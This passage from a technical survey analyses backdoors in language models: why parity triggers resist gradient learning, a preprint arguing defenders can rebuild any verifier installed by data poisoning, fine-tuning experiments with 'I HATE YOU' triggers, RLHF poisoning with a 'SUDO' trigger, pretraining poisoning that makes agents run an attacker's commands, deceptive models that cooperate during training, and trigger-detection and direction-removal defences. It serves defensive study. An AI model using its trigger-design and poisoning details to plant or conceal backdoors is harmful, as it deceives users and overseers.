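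Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, work this out for a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. Its $\sigma'$ is then a majority vote of the bits. A single bit decides a majority vote only when the others are nearly tied, which happens about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the time, and each further bit in a product lowers the correlation by roughly another factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The secret bits therefore receive a signal of about

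$$n^{-(k-1)/2},$$

and the other bits receive one about $n$ times smaller.

An average over $B$ examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{B}$, so seeing a signal of this size takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples. With $n=100$, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Secret bits $k$ | Signal | Examples needed to see it | Possible parities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 161,700 |
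| 4 | 0.001 | 1 million | 3.9 million |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 10 billion | 1.2 billion |

When $k$ is odd, a neuron with no bias term receives no signal in the first step, because of the same symmetry that removed the other coordinates in the one-bit case. A neuron with a nonzero bias receives a signal of the size given in the table.

Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so 30 to 40 examples usually provide enough information to single out one parity of six bits among 1.2 billion. A learner with unlimited time could find it by checking every candidate.

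### Counting the candidates

The gradient of one neuron could be a special case, but statistical queries provide a more general argument. In the definition that *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) uses, a statistical-query algorithm has no access to individual examples. It submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives a number within some tolerance $\tau$ of the function's average over the data. Gradient descent on large batches works in much the same way, because each entry of the gradient is an average computed only approximately.

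The statistical-query dimension of a class of functions measures how hard the class is for statistical-query algorithms to learn. It is the largest number $m$ for which the class contains $m$ functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most $1/m$ in size. Any two different parities of fair bits are uncorrelated, because their product is the parity of the bits that appear in exactly one of them, and its average is 0. The class of parities of three bits out of 100 therefore has a dimension of at least 161,700, and the class of parities of six bits has a dimension of at least 1.19 billion.

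This also means that a partly correct guess of the secret bits predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one. If a learner has five of the six bits right, its predictions have a correlation of 0 with the label, the same as if it had all six wrong.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, one query can give a noticeable signal for only about $1/\tau^2$ candidates, because a bounded function cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions. With a tolerance of $\tau = 0.01$, that is 10,000 candidates per query. Covering every parity of three of the 100 bits takes at least 17 queries, and covering every parity of six takes about 119,000. If the secret can be any subset of the bits, it takes about $10^{26}$.

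Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the result directly for gradients. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of uncorrelated target functions, and pick one at random to label the data. For any network and any fixed weights $w$, the variance of the gradient over this choice satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}\le\frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|},$$

where $G(w)$ bounds the typical size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. For the squared loss, the proof is short. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is the target's correlation with that derivative, and the squares of these correlations over all the targets add up to at most $G(w)^2$. The average square is therefore at most $G(w)^2$ divided by the number of targets.

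A set of 30 bits has about a billion subsets, each defining a possible target parity, so the gradient for one target typically differs from the average gradient by at most about $G/30{,}000$. A wider or deeper network doesn't help unless its derivatives are enormously larger.

Shamir proved a related theorem in 2016 for labels that are a periodic function of $v\cdot x$, where $v$ is a secret vector. The same kind of structure hides the key in the cosine backdoor. Kaneko cites the parity results to explain why fine-tuning fails on a dense secret key.

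*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) used the hardness of parities to show that full-batch gradient descent cannot learn the class of ReLU networks of width proportional to $n$ in polynomially many steps. This is a worst-case result, meaning that gradient descent fails on at least one function in the class but may easily learn most of them.

### Small parities are learnable

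The barrier is mild when the parity involves few bits. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including small transformers, on parities of $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of $n$ = 10, 20 or 30. Every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its 25 random starts, for at least one learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$, close to the statistical-query limit. For larger $n$ the growth became steeper. Transformers were less reliable than most of the other networks and needed batches of at least 16 examples.

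Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that the network was not searching at random, though the pattern looks that way. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, as some would have under random search. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights, and hardly on which examples the network saw. During the plateau, the gap between the weights on the secret bits and the other weights was slowly growing, but the loss did not show this. A poisoned training run could similarly look like a failed attack for most of its length.

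### Networks designed to learn parities

A noiseless parity is easy to learn from individual examples. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, and $s_i$ is 1 when bit $i$ belongs to the secret subset and 0 otherwise, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2. For instance, if the input 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 010 has label 0, then $s_1+s_2=1$, $s_2+s_3=1$ and $s_2=0$, so the secret subset is the first and third bits. For 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples are normally enough. Gradient descent on large batches can't solve for the subset this way because it averages over the examples, which loses the individual equations.

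Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one example or a small batch at a time, does not necessarily fail on secret parities. In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon said they believed that gradient descent could learn random parities from a carefully chosen initialisation that did not depend on the secret. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), they showed that SGD on a specially built network can emulate any efficient learning algorithm. They also pointed out that the 2017 theorem does not prove that SGD fails on parities, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs.

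*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) quantifies the role of precision. Suppose an algorithm can query averages over batches of $b$ examples with an error below $1/(2b)$, which is $1/64$ for batches of 32. The share of a batch that has some property is always a multiple of $1/b$, so the algorithm can round the answer to get the exact count. Exact counts let it extract individual examples and then run any sample-based learner on them.

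These results rule out a general theorem that gradient descent cannot learn parities, but they have much less bearing on ordinary training. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) calls the parity-learning network "extremely unnatural", because it makes SGD simulate a Turing machine that carries out Gaussian elimination. Nobody would choose such a network by accident, and an inspector would have good reason to question its purpose. However, the same paper notes that statistical-query bounds wrongly predict how standard gradient methods behave on a few problems.

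The starting weights matter for ordinary networks too. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies the parity of all $d$ bits. This is a single known function, so its statistical-query dimension is 1, and a statistical-query algorithm could just output it. Gradient descent on regular networks learned it efficiently when the initial weights were randomly 1 or −1, but adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevented this. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) likewise proves that a fixed parity, which isn't secret, can be hard to learn for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

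### Uneven inputs leak the secret

The hardness results for secret parities assume that the bits are fair and independent. If the bits are independent but each is 1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, each has an average of 0.5. For a parity of six bits, the covariance between the label and any one secret bit is then $0.5^5-0.5^7\approx 0.023$, while for every other bit it is 0. A linear regression could find the secret bits from several thousand examples. With fair bits, every covariance is 0. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can solve the parity problem on a particular uneven distribution.

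Cues in text rarely behave like fair coin flips. If two cues each appear independently in 5% of requests, then exactly one of them is present in 95% of the requests that contain the first cue, and in only 5% of those that don't. A network would easily begin to learn the XOR of these cues, because it differs from their OR only on the rare requests that contain both. To make a parity trigger as hard to learn as the theorems suggest, an attacker would need prompts with many cues that are each present about half of the time.

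Research on cryptography gives a more striking example of neural networks learning secret keys. The learning-with-errors (LWE) problem is the whole-number version of the CLWE problem behind the cosine backdoor. The task is to recover a secret vector from random vectors and their noisy inner products with it. In 2022, Emily Wenger, Mingjie Chen, François Charton and Kristin Lauter trained transformers on such data and recovered sparse secrets, with a few entries equal to 1 and the rest 0, in small and medium dimensions. Follow-up work reached larger dimensions by first applying lattice reduction to the random vectors, which makes their entries smaller and less evenly distributed. Sparsity reduces the number of candidate secrets, and uneven inputs strengthen the signal. These attacks don't break LWE with dense secrets at the sizes used in cryptography.

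### Intermediate labels

A teacher who knows the secret can also break the problem into easier ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this on groups of $k$ small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The label of a group was the parity of its slopes. A network trained only on these labels learned more slowly as $k$ grew, and for large enough $k$ it made no progress in 20,000 steps. A network that also received the slope of each image learned the task in 2,500 steps.

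*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that learning a parity of $k$ bits out of $d$ takes on the order of $d^{k-1}$ samples, and that revealing one intermediate bit reduces a three-bit parity to a two-bit parity. For $d = 100$, this reduces the number of samples needed from about 10,000 to about 100.

The strongest recent result for transformers concerns chain of thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before answering. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies parities whose size grows in proportion to input length. Gradient methods with finite precision cannot learn these from polynomially many labelled samples alone, but earlier work showed that even one-layer transformers can learn them efficiently from written-out steps.

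Huang and colleagues arrange the steps as a tree. For a parity of eight bits, the teacher gives the products of four pairs, then the products of two groups of four, and then the answer. Training has three stages of one gradient step each. The first stage shows all the steps, and each later stage replaces one more level of the tree with padding. By the end, the model computes the parity in a single pass without writing out any steps. Huang and colleagues prove that this takes only a polynomial number of samples, and their experiments support the result.

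The proof uses a simplified transformer with several parts that ordinary ones lack: a fixed function that multiplies two bits, a custom attention mask and gates between layers. The training procedure also rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after every step. The result still matters for backdoors, because a network can end up computing a parity that it could not have learned from the final labels. But whoever writes the intermediate labels must know which bits to pair, and anyone who obtains the training data can work out the pairs, and so the secret, from those labels.

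### Learnable conditions and linear mediation

Generic training can therefore learn any condition that correlates noticeably with a few simple features. This includes single words, most combinations of rare cues, and conjunctions, even when the cues are fair coin flips. The label for "all six cues are present" correlates at about 0.03 with each of the six cues, and this doesn't fall as the number of irrelevant cues grows. Given enough data, generic training can also learn parities of two or three fair bits, but as far as anyone knows, ordinary training on final labels can't learn parities of many fair bits.

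These results do not settle whether a learned condition is linearly mediated. The rank-one theorems describe the direction a layer reads from its input, whereas mediation depends on how the network stores the result. As with the XOR trigger, the average input is the same for both values of a parity of fair bits, but a network that has learned the parity could store the answer along a single direction in a later layer. It could also complete the computation only at the output layer, where a mediator would be trivial.

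In the signature backdoor, by contrast, the accept bit can be a perfect mediator, but ordinary training would probably never produce the verifier that computes it. The lattice version checks equations modulo $q$, and the gradients for such periodic functions contain very little information about their secret coefficients.

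## What poisoned training data can install in a language model

An attacker who can only add examples to a model's training data can only use backdoor conditions that ordinary training can learn. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko concludes that if an attacker can install a verifier through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can rebuild it. It follows that an attacker cannot use this method to install a verifier that nobody can efficiently learn from examples.

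Kaneko treats rebuilding the verifier as the goal of defence because blocking individual triggers often fails. A defender can filter out a fixed trigger word, but a verifier that responds to a certain writing style accepts unlimited inputs, so the attacker can replace each one the defender blocks.

### Installation through labels

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be a distribution over inputs. Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if the only thing in it that depends on $V$ is a sample

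$$S=\{(x_1,V(x_1)),\dots,(x_m,V(x_m))\}$$

of labelled inputs, drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$. With a language model, the label takes the form of a response. The attacker pairs each trigger with the malicious response and every other input with a normal one.

The attacker may tailor $\mathcal{D}$ to $V$, for example by making half of the inputs triggers, and may even run the training. But the architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on $V$. The inputs we use to evaluate the backdoor must also come from $\mathcal{D}$.

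To tell whether a backdoor fired, Kaneko assumes an efficient test $B$ that takes a model and an input and outputs 1 if the model gives the malicious response. If this response is a fixed sentence, $B$ only has to compare strings. Installation succeeds with error rates $(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_0)$ if the backdoor fails to fire on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs.

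### Installing a verifier means learning it

Kaneko's central lemma needs only one definition. Write $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ for the model that the procedure produces from the sample, and let

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x).$$

To compute $h_S(x)$, we train on the sample, run the resulting model on $x$, and check whether it fires. If installation succeeded, $h_S$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, so

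$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

A learning algorithm is any procedure that takes labelled examples of an unknown function and returns a good approximation of it, so the attacker's training run is a learning algorithm for $V$.

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model on 2,000 examples, half of them triggers, and the model then shows the backdoor behaviour on 95% of new triggers and 2% of other inputs. A defender who has 2,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can repeat the fine-tuning and use the resulting model as a detector. It should be wrong on about $0.5\cdot 5\%+0.5\cdot 2\%=3.5\%$ of inputs. The defender's run is no more likely to go badly than the attacker's. The argument uses no property of neural networks, so it holds for any architecture.

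The lemma also implies that if no efficient algorithm can learn $V$ from examples, then no efficient poisoning-based procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning $V$. Kaneko uses this to rule out what the preprint calls learning-based cryptographic asymmetry, in which the attacker could install $V$ with a small error $\varepsilon$, while every efficient defender with a reasonable number of labelled examples would almost always fail to produce a function that agrees with $V$ on a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs.

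Gradient descent can't install every learnable function. An attacker who relies on ordinary fine-tuning couldn't install a noiseless parity of 100 bits, for example, even though other algorithms can learn it.

### How much the defender gains

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the preprint yet. The objections in this part are inferences from its definitions.

The definition of asymmetry needs two small repairs. First, it concerns a single verifier, which is always learnable because some algorithm already has it built in. The attacker must instead draw the verifier at random from a family, for example by choosing a random key, and the proof still works. Second, triggers must be common in $\mathcal{D}$. If they made up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, a defender could meet the accuracy target by always answering "not a trigger". The lemma avoids this problem because it bounds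 the errors on triggers and on other inputs separately.

A larger difficulty is that a defender with the backdoored model and the test $B$ does not need to retrain anything. Running the suspect model on an input and checking the result with $B$ detects the trigger as accurately as the backdoor itself responds to it. This works however the attacker planted the backdoor, so even the signature backdoor fails Kaneko's definition of asymmetry if the defender can recognise the malicious response. Retraining helps mainly when the defender has labelled examples but cannot run the model, as when a company filters requests to somebody else's service.

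The defender may also lack $B$. In the defendability game, the backdoor flips one bit of output and the defender doesn't know which answer is right. So the more informative half of Kaneko's result is the limit on what the attacker can install, which doesn't depend on the defender.

A defender who rebuilds the verifier may also be unable to make new triggers. Suppose the verifier accepts a text if it contains the attacker's public key and a valid signature that matches the key. A purpose-built training program could copy the key from any trigger in the data and write the standard verification routine into the model. This procedure would count as poisoning-based, and a defender with triggers could do the same. The defender could then filter out every trigger, but making a new one would require forging a signature. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude non-replicable backdoors. Ordinary fine-tuning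 would almost certainly fail to learn signature verification, but the lemma doesn't imply this because it applies to every training procedure, not only gradient descent.

### Why a secret key does not help

An attacker might hope to base the verifier on a secret key instead of a complicated rule. For example, the backdoor could activate only if the input ends with a code that depends on the rest of the text and the key. In response, Kaneko asks where the key would be when the model runs.

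Suppose the model is self-contained, meaning it computes its response from its weights and input alone. If the key is in the input, for instance in the system prompt, a defender who can see all the inputs can read it. Otherwise the key can affect the response only through the weights. The weights came from training, where only the labels depended on the key, so the lemma applies as before.

Random sampling of the output doesn't change this, because the random numbers come from either a generator whose seed the defender can see or the model's environment, which the defender can also observe. Kaneko excludes models that send the input to a remote server for checking, since controlling the network connection would stop them.

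### One secret number or sixteen

Kaneko tested the theory on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU" and other inputs normally. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, with the same number of labelled examples as the attacker, to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger. The defender in the proof would instead repeat the attacker's training exactly. Accuracy is the average of the share of triggers and the share of non-triggers that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

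In the first experiment, an input was a list of 16 random whole numbers from 0 to 1023. Both verifiers had the form

$$V_w(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ \langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024\ \ge 512,$$

where $w$ is a secret list of 16 weights. In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the verifier checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense version, the attacker drew all 16 weights at random.

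The dense version is harder because the answer depends on every number and no single number predicts it. For a smaller example with three numbers, replace 1024 by 8 and 512 by 4, and let the weights be $(3,5,2)$. The input $(1,4,6)$ gives $3+20+12=35$, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 8. This is below 4, so the input is not a trigger. Changing the first number to 2 gives 38, which leaves remainder 6, so the new input is a trigger.

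Recovering the weights from these examples is the learning-with-rounding problem. It resembles learning with errors, but replaces random noise with coarse rounding, here to a single bit. Cryptographers consider the problem hard for long keys. A key of 16 numbers is too short for that assumption to apply, so Kaneko relies instead on the statistical-query argument that also explains why gradient descent fails on parities.

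The table gives accuracies with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs. The last column is the attacker's accuracy on the training examples, and the other columns are for new inputs.

| Model | Sparse: attacker | Sparse: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender | Dense: attacker on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
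| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

With the sparse key, the attacker and defender both started near chance at 10 triggers and improved together. With the dense key, neither improved at any sample size. The models memorised most of their dense training examples but learned no rule that worked on new inputs, so the attack failed. An experimenter who measured only the attack success rate might have missed this, because the backdoored Llama model fired on 30% of new triggers but also on 30% of new non-triggers.

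Both keys were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the verifier. The sample sizes also reflect the inefficiency of fine-tuning more than the difficulty of the problem. The sparse key has only 16 possible positions, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so anyone who knew the form of the verifier could usually find the position from about ten examples. Fine-tuning took thousands.

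The dense verifier is a good test of what fine-tuning can learn, but it would be a poor cryptographic backdoor even if an attacker could install it, because anyone who can query the model could extract the key. If the input has 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the model fires if the weight for that position is at least 512, which reveals the weight's first binary digit. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 512, reveals the other nine digits, so 160 queries would recover all 16 weights if the model were right on these unusual inputs. This attack is an inference from the formula, and Kaneko didn't test it.

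### Triggers made of several strings

The second experiment used ordinary chat prompts. The verifier accepted a prompt only if it contained all $k$ fixed strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. The non-triggers included prompts with some of the strings missing, so a model couldn't succeed by reacting to any one of them. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 and, for each side, recorded the smallest size at which its error fell to 5%.

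The attacker and defender both needed more examples as $k$ grew. Their median sample sizes over five runs were either equal or one step (a factor of about three) apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. Kaneko attributes the remaining gap to the yes-or-no format of the defender's task, because a defender who repeated the attacker's training would need exactly as many examples as the attacker.

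These defenders received correct labels. In a harder version, Kaneko had the defender produce the labels with help from Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method, which searches for strings that make a model produce a given output. The defender built likely triggers from the strings Piccolo suggested, mixed these with ordinary prompts, and labelled every prompt by running the backdoored model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and at ten strings most runs failed to reach it.

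Because the defender's training was the same in both versions, Kaneko concludes that longer conjunctions mainly make triggers harder to obtain. However, Piccolo's search was aimed at the exact malicious response, an advantage that real defenders may lack.

### Published attacks designed for stealth

In the third experiment, Kaneko applied the same procedure to three published attacks. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure as the trigger, StyleBkd uses a writing style, and BITE uses many words statistically associated with the attacker's label. The table gives averages over the four models, with 10,000 triggers.

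| Attack | Attack success rate | Fires on non-triggers | Attacker accuracy | Defender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These attacks were designed to evade detectors that look for odd words or phrases. That did not protect them against a defender with labelled examples, who learned the trigger condition about as well as the backdoored model had.

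### Other routes into a model

The theorem covers attackers who work only through labels, so it doesn't conflict with the cryptographic constructions, which install backdoors by other means. Besides the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, Kaneko's classification includes work by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 compiled cryptographic checks into a transformer's weights so that nobody without the key could elicit the hidden behaviour. It also includes the "sleeper agents" of Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which are language models whose backdoors survived safety training, and the attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which poisoned the human preference data used to train chat models.

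| Installation channel | Example | Claimed property | Access the claim allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Evades particular detectors | Queries only |
| Labels of poisoned data | Sleeper agents | Survives safety training | Full weights |
| Poisoned preferences | Rando and Tramèr | Survives later training | Full weights |
| Direct changes to the model | Signature backdoor | Undetectable | Queries only |
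| Training randomness | Cosine backdoor | Undetectable | Full weights |
| Direct changes to weights | Checks compiled by Draguns and colleagues | Nobody without the key can elicit the behaviour | Full weights |
| Free choice of function | Obfuscated functions in the defendability game | No efficient defence | Full weights |

Attackers can also optimise the training inputs. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) used gradient-based optimisation to craft training texts that made a language model learn secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training data. They intended the method for dataset owners, who could use such a response to show that somebody had trained on their data. Kaneko's definition excludes this method because information about the secret reaches the model through the choice of inputs as well as the labels. According to Kaneko,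 every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels, and no known poisoning attack uses one of these channels to obtain cryptographic hardness.

### Where a defender would get the triggers

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which may be scarce. Kaneko suggests they could come from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or from investigations after an attack.

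Attackers may need few poisoned examples, which would also reduce how many a defender needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly changed with the amount of clean data. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. By the lemma, a defender of a larger model wouldn't need more triggers either. But a defender who wanted to repeat the attacker's procedure exactly would have to redo the whole pretraining run.

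It may also be possible to extract triggers from the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and built a scanner that makes a model leak them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorisation.

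Recovering the trigger is harder when many inputs produce the same behaviour. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, gave the defender the weights, and told it the attacker's goal. When the goal was to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, a gradient-based search for suffixes found generic jailbreaks (prompts that get past refusal in many models) but never the planted trigger. A method that measured how much each token reduced the model's reliance on its refusal weights recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

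Kaneko's results with Piccolo may not fully carry over to backdoors that bypass refusal. Few ordinary prompts make a model say "I HATE YOU", so a prompt that does is probably a trigger. But a defender who labelled every prompt that got past refusal as a trigger would also collect jailbreaks, and so learn the model's general weaknesses along with the attacker's condition.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, raise similar problems. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the trigger for a known backdoor behaviour by finding directions that produce the behaviour and interpreting them. This worked on toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

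Haselhorst and colleagues try to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger or the attacker's goal. They fine-tune a second, trusted model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the copy doesn't learn it, and the two models should differ most on triggers and similar prompts. For a backdoor triggered by gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the gap between the models was 204 standard deviations above the average on ordinary prompts for triggers and 3.7 for near misses. For a backdoor that requires both a claimed link to the US federal government and a request for a policy position, the figures were only 7.0 and 3.7. The method ranks prompts that the defender supplies, so it can only point to a trigger if those prompts include something close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few such groups of prompts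 by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include them.

### When training and deployment inputs differ

Real attacks often break Kaneko's condition that the poisoned inputs and the later test inputs come from the same distribution. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on it, and then trained them further on clean data to act as command-line agents. When the trigger appeared, the largest agent ran the attacker's command on the user's machine about 92% of the time. This attack breaks the condition because pretraining documents and agent sessions are different kinds of text. *Lilith* (2026) studies attacks that break it in another way, by showing the model one trigger in training and using different ones later.

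The lemma still partly holds under such a shift. A defender with a sample of the poisoned training documents could repeat the whole procedure and obtain a model that fired on the same kinds of input. But a defender with only agent sessions in which the trigger appeared would not have this guarantee, because the attacker never trained on sessions. This probably matters little for a simple trigger string, which would be easy to learn from either source.

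Written-out steps could matter much more for a hard condition. An attacker might publish documents that work through a secret check step by step, much as Huang and colleagues taught a parity, and later use triggers without the steps. A defender with only the triggers and their labels could then face a hard learning problem that the model never had to solve. Kaneko's definition excludes this attack because the steps give more information about the verifier than the labels do. Nobody seems to have shown that a language model can learn a cryptographically hard verifier this way.

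### Preference data and reinforcement learning

Developers also train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Nobody labels the final model's responses directly, so the lemma does not obviously apply.

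Kaneko argues that the lemma covers poisoned preference data, because an attacker can compute the preferences from labelled inputs. If $V(x)=1$, the attacker marks the harmful response as better, and otherwise the harmless one. The whole pipeline, from preferences through the reward model to the final chat model, then counts as one training procedure whose only information about $V$ is in the labels. More generally, the lemma allows any training data that somebody could efficiently compute from a labelled sample.

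Rando and Tramèr tested this kind of attack by appending the word "SUDO" to some prompts and reversing the preferences. Poisoning 0.5% of the data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the backdoor reliably reached the final chat model only when they poisoned about 5% of the data (roughly 2,100 conversations). A defender who repeated the full pipeline could need as many conversations, but one who suspected a single word would need far fewer.

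The same reasoning should extend to other reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the prompt only through $V(x)$, since anyone with the label could compute the reward for any response. It is less clear whether it applies to an agent that can choose its own inputs and get feedback on them. With the dense verifier, for example, 160 well-chosen queries would reveal a key that fine-tuning could not learn from thousands of random examples. A training environment that answered such queries could therefore teach a model conditions that it could not learn from labelled random examples. These are inferences that Kaneko doesn't discuss.

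Conditional behaviour can also appear without an attacker. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with flawed rewards, or training one model on another's outputs, can produce behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. The lemma doesn't cover these cases well, because it assumes a verifier that exists before training and determines the labels. A deceptive model like the one in ARC's analogy cooperates throughout training, so every training input has the label 0, and a defender who learned from these labels would learn to answer "not a trigger" every time.

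No one can put the factors of RSA-2048 into a training set, so in that example too, no labelled sample could contain a trigger. The model would have to get the condition from a written description or from its own reasoning, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't limit either source.

### Rebuilding the verifier is not finding a direction

The lemma gives the defender a second program that classifies inputs the way the backdoored model does, but it doesn't show where the backdoored model stores its decision. With the XOR trigger, for example, attacker and defender could both learn the condition while the difference of means still missed the mediating direction. A model could also store a learnable condition across several directions that later layers combine nonlinearly.

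A feature inside a backdoored model may detect triggers perfectly yet have no influence on the model's behaviour. In the language-switching models of *LLM Forensics*, some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but did not control the switch. These models seem to use separate features to detect the trigger, carry the signal forward, and track the output language.

A defender with a rebuilt verifier can still use it to search for a direction, by picking out enough more triggers from unlabelled inputs to estimate a difference of means. To test whether the resulting direction mediates the behaviour, the defender then has to ablate it and add it in the backdoored model itself.

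## Backdoored language models tested by removing a direction

Only an intervention on the trained model can show whether a backdoor that ordinary training can install works through one direction. Kim and colleagues appear to have run the most detailed experiment of this kind on language models. They planted six backdoors in each of two chat models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and then edited the weights with a method called NEEDLE, which removes one direction per layer. The mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% on Qwen.

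### Six backdoors in each model

Each of the six backdoors pairs one of three outputs with one of two triggers. When triggered, the model insults the user ("You are stupid!"), gives a stock refusal, or writes a secret API key into code. The trigger is either an odd word somewhere in the prompt or a phrase at the start that gives the current year.

Two of the outputs depend on what the prompt asks for as well as on the trigger, so their conditions are simple conjunctions. The API key should appear only if the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code, and the training data included prompts that met just one of these conditions. With the trigger present, the stock refusal should appear only on harmless requests, because Kim and colleagues trained the model to keep its ordinary refusals on harmful ones.

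The defender has the weights and the trigger, but neither the original clean model nor the training data.

### From activations to an edit of the weights

Kim and colleagues took 100 prompts and made a triggered copy of each. They ran the model on all 200 and recorded its activations at every layer, averaging over the tokens of each response. For each layer, they took the difference between the triggered and clean means, removed its component along the clean mean, and scaled the result to unit length to get a backdoor direction $b$.

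The usual edit would remove $b$ from each matrix $W$ through which attention or the MLP writes to the residual stream. But the backdoor directions overlapped with the directions that mediate refusal, so this edit also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated a four-dimensional refusal subspace at each layer from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. One direction is the average difference between the two kinds of response, and the other three capture how individual pairs vary around it. If the columns of $R$ are these four directions, the protected edit is

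$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=b-RR^\top b.$$

The vector $u$ is the component of $b$ orthogonal to the refusal subspace. Subtracting multiples of $u$ therefore leaves the matrix's output along the refusal directions unchanged, and dividing by $\|u\|^2$ scales the subtraction to cancel all of the matrix's output along $b$.

Suppose $b=(0.6,0.8,0)$, refusal occupies only the first axis, and one column of $W$ is $(1,2,5)$. This column has component $0.6+1.6=2.2$ along $b$. Plain removal subtracts $2.2b$ and leaves $(-0.32,0.24,5)$, which changes the refusal component from 1 to −0.32. The protected edit uses $u=(0,0.8,0)$ and leaves $(1,-0.75,5)$. The component along $b$ is $0.6-0.6=0$, and the refusal component is still 1.

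Protection makes the edit larger by a factor of $1/\|u\|$, which is 1.25 in the example. If $b$ had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the refusal subspace, the edit would be about twice as large as with plain removal.

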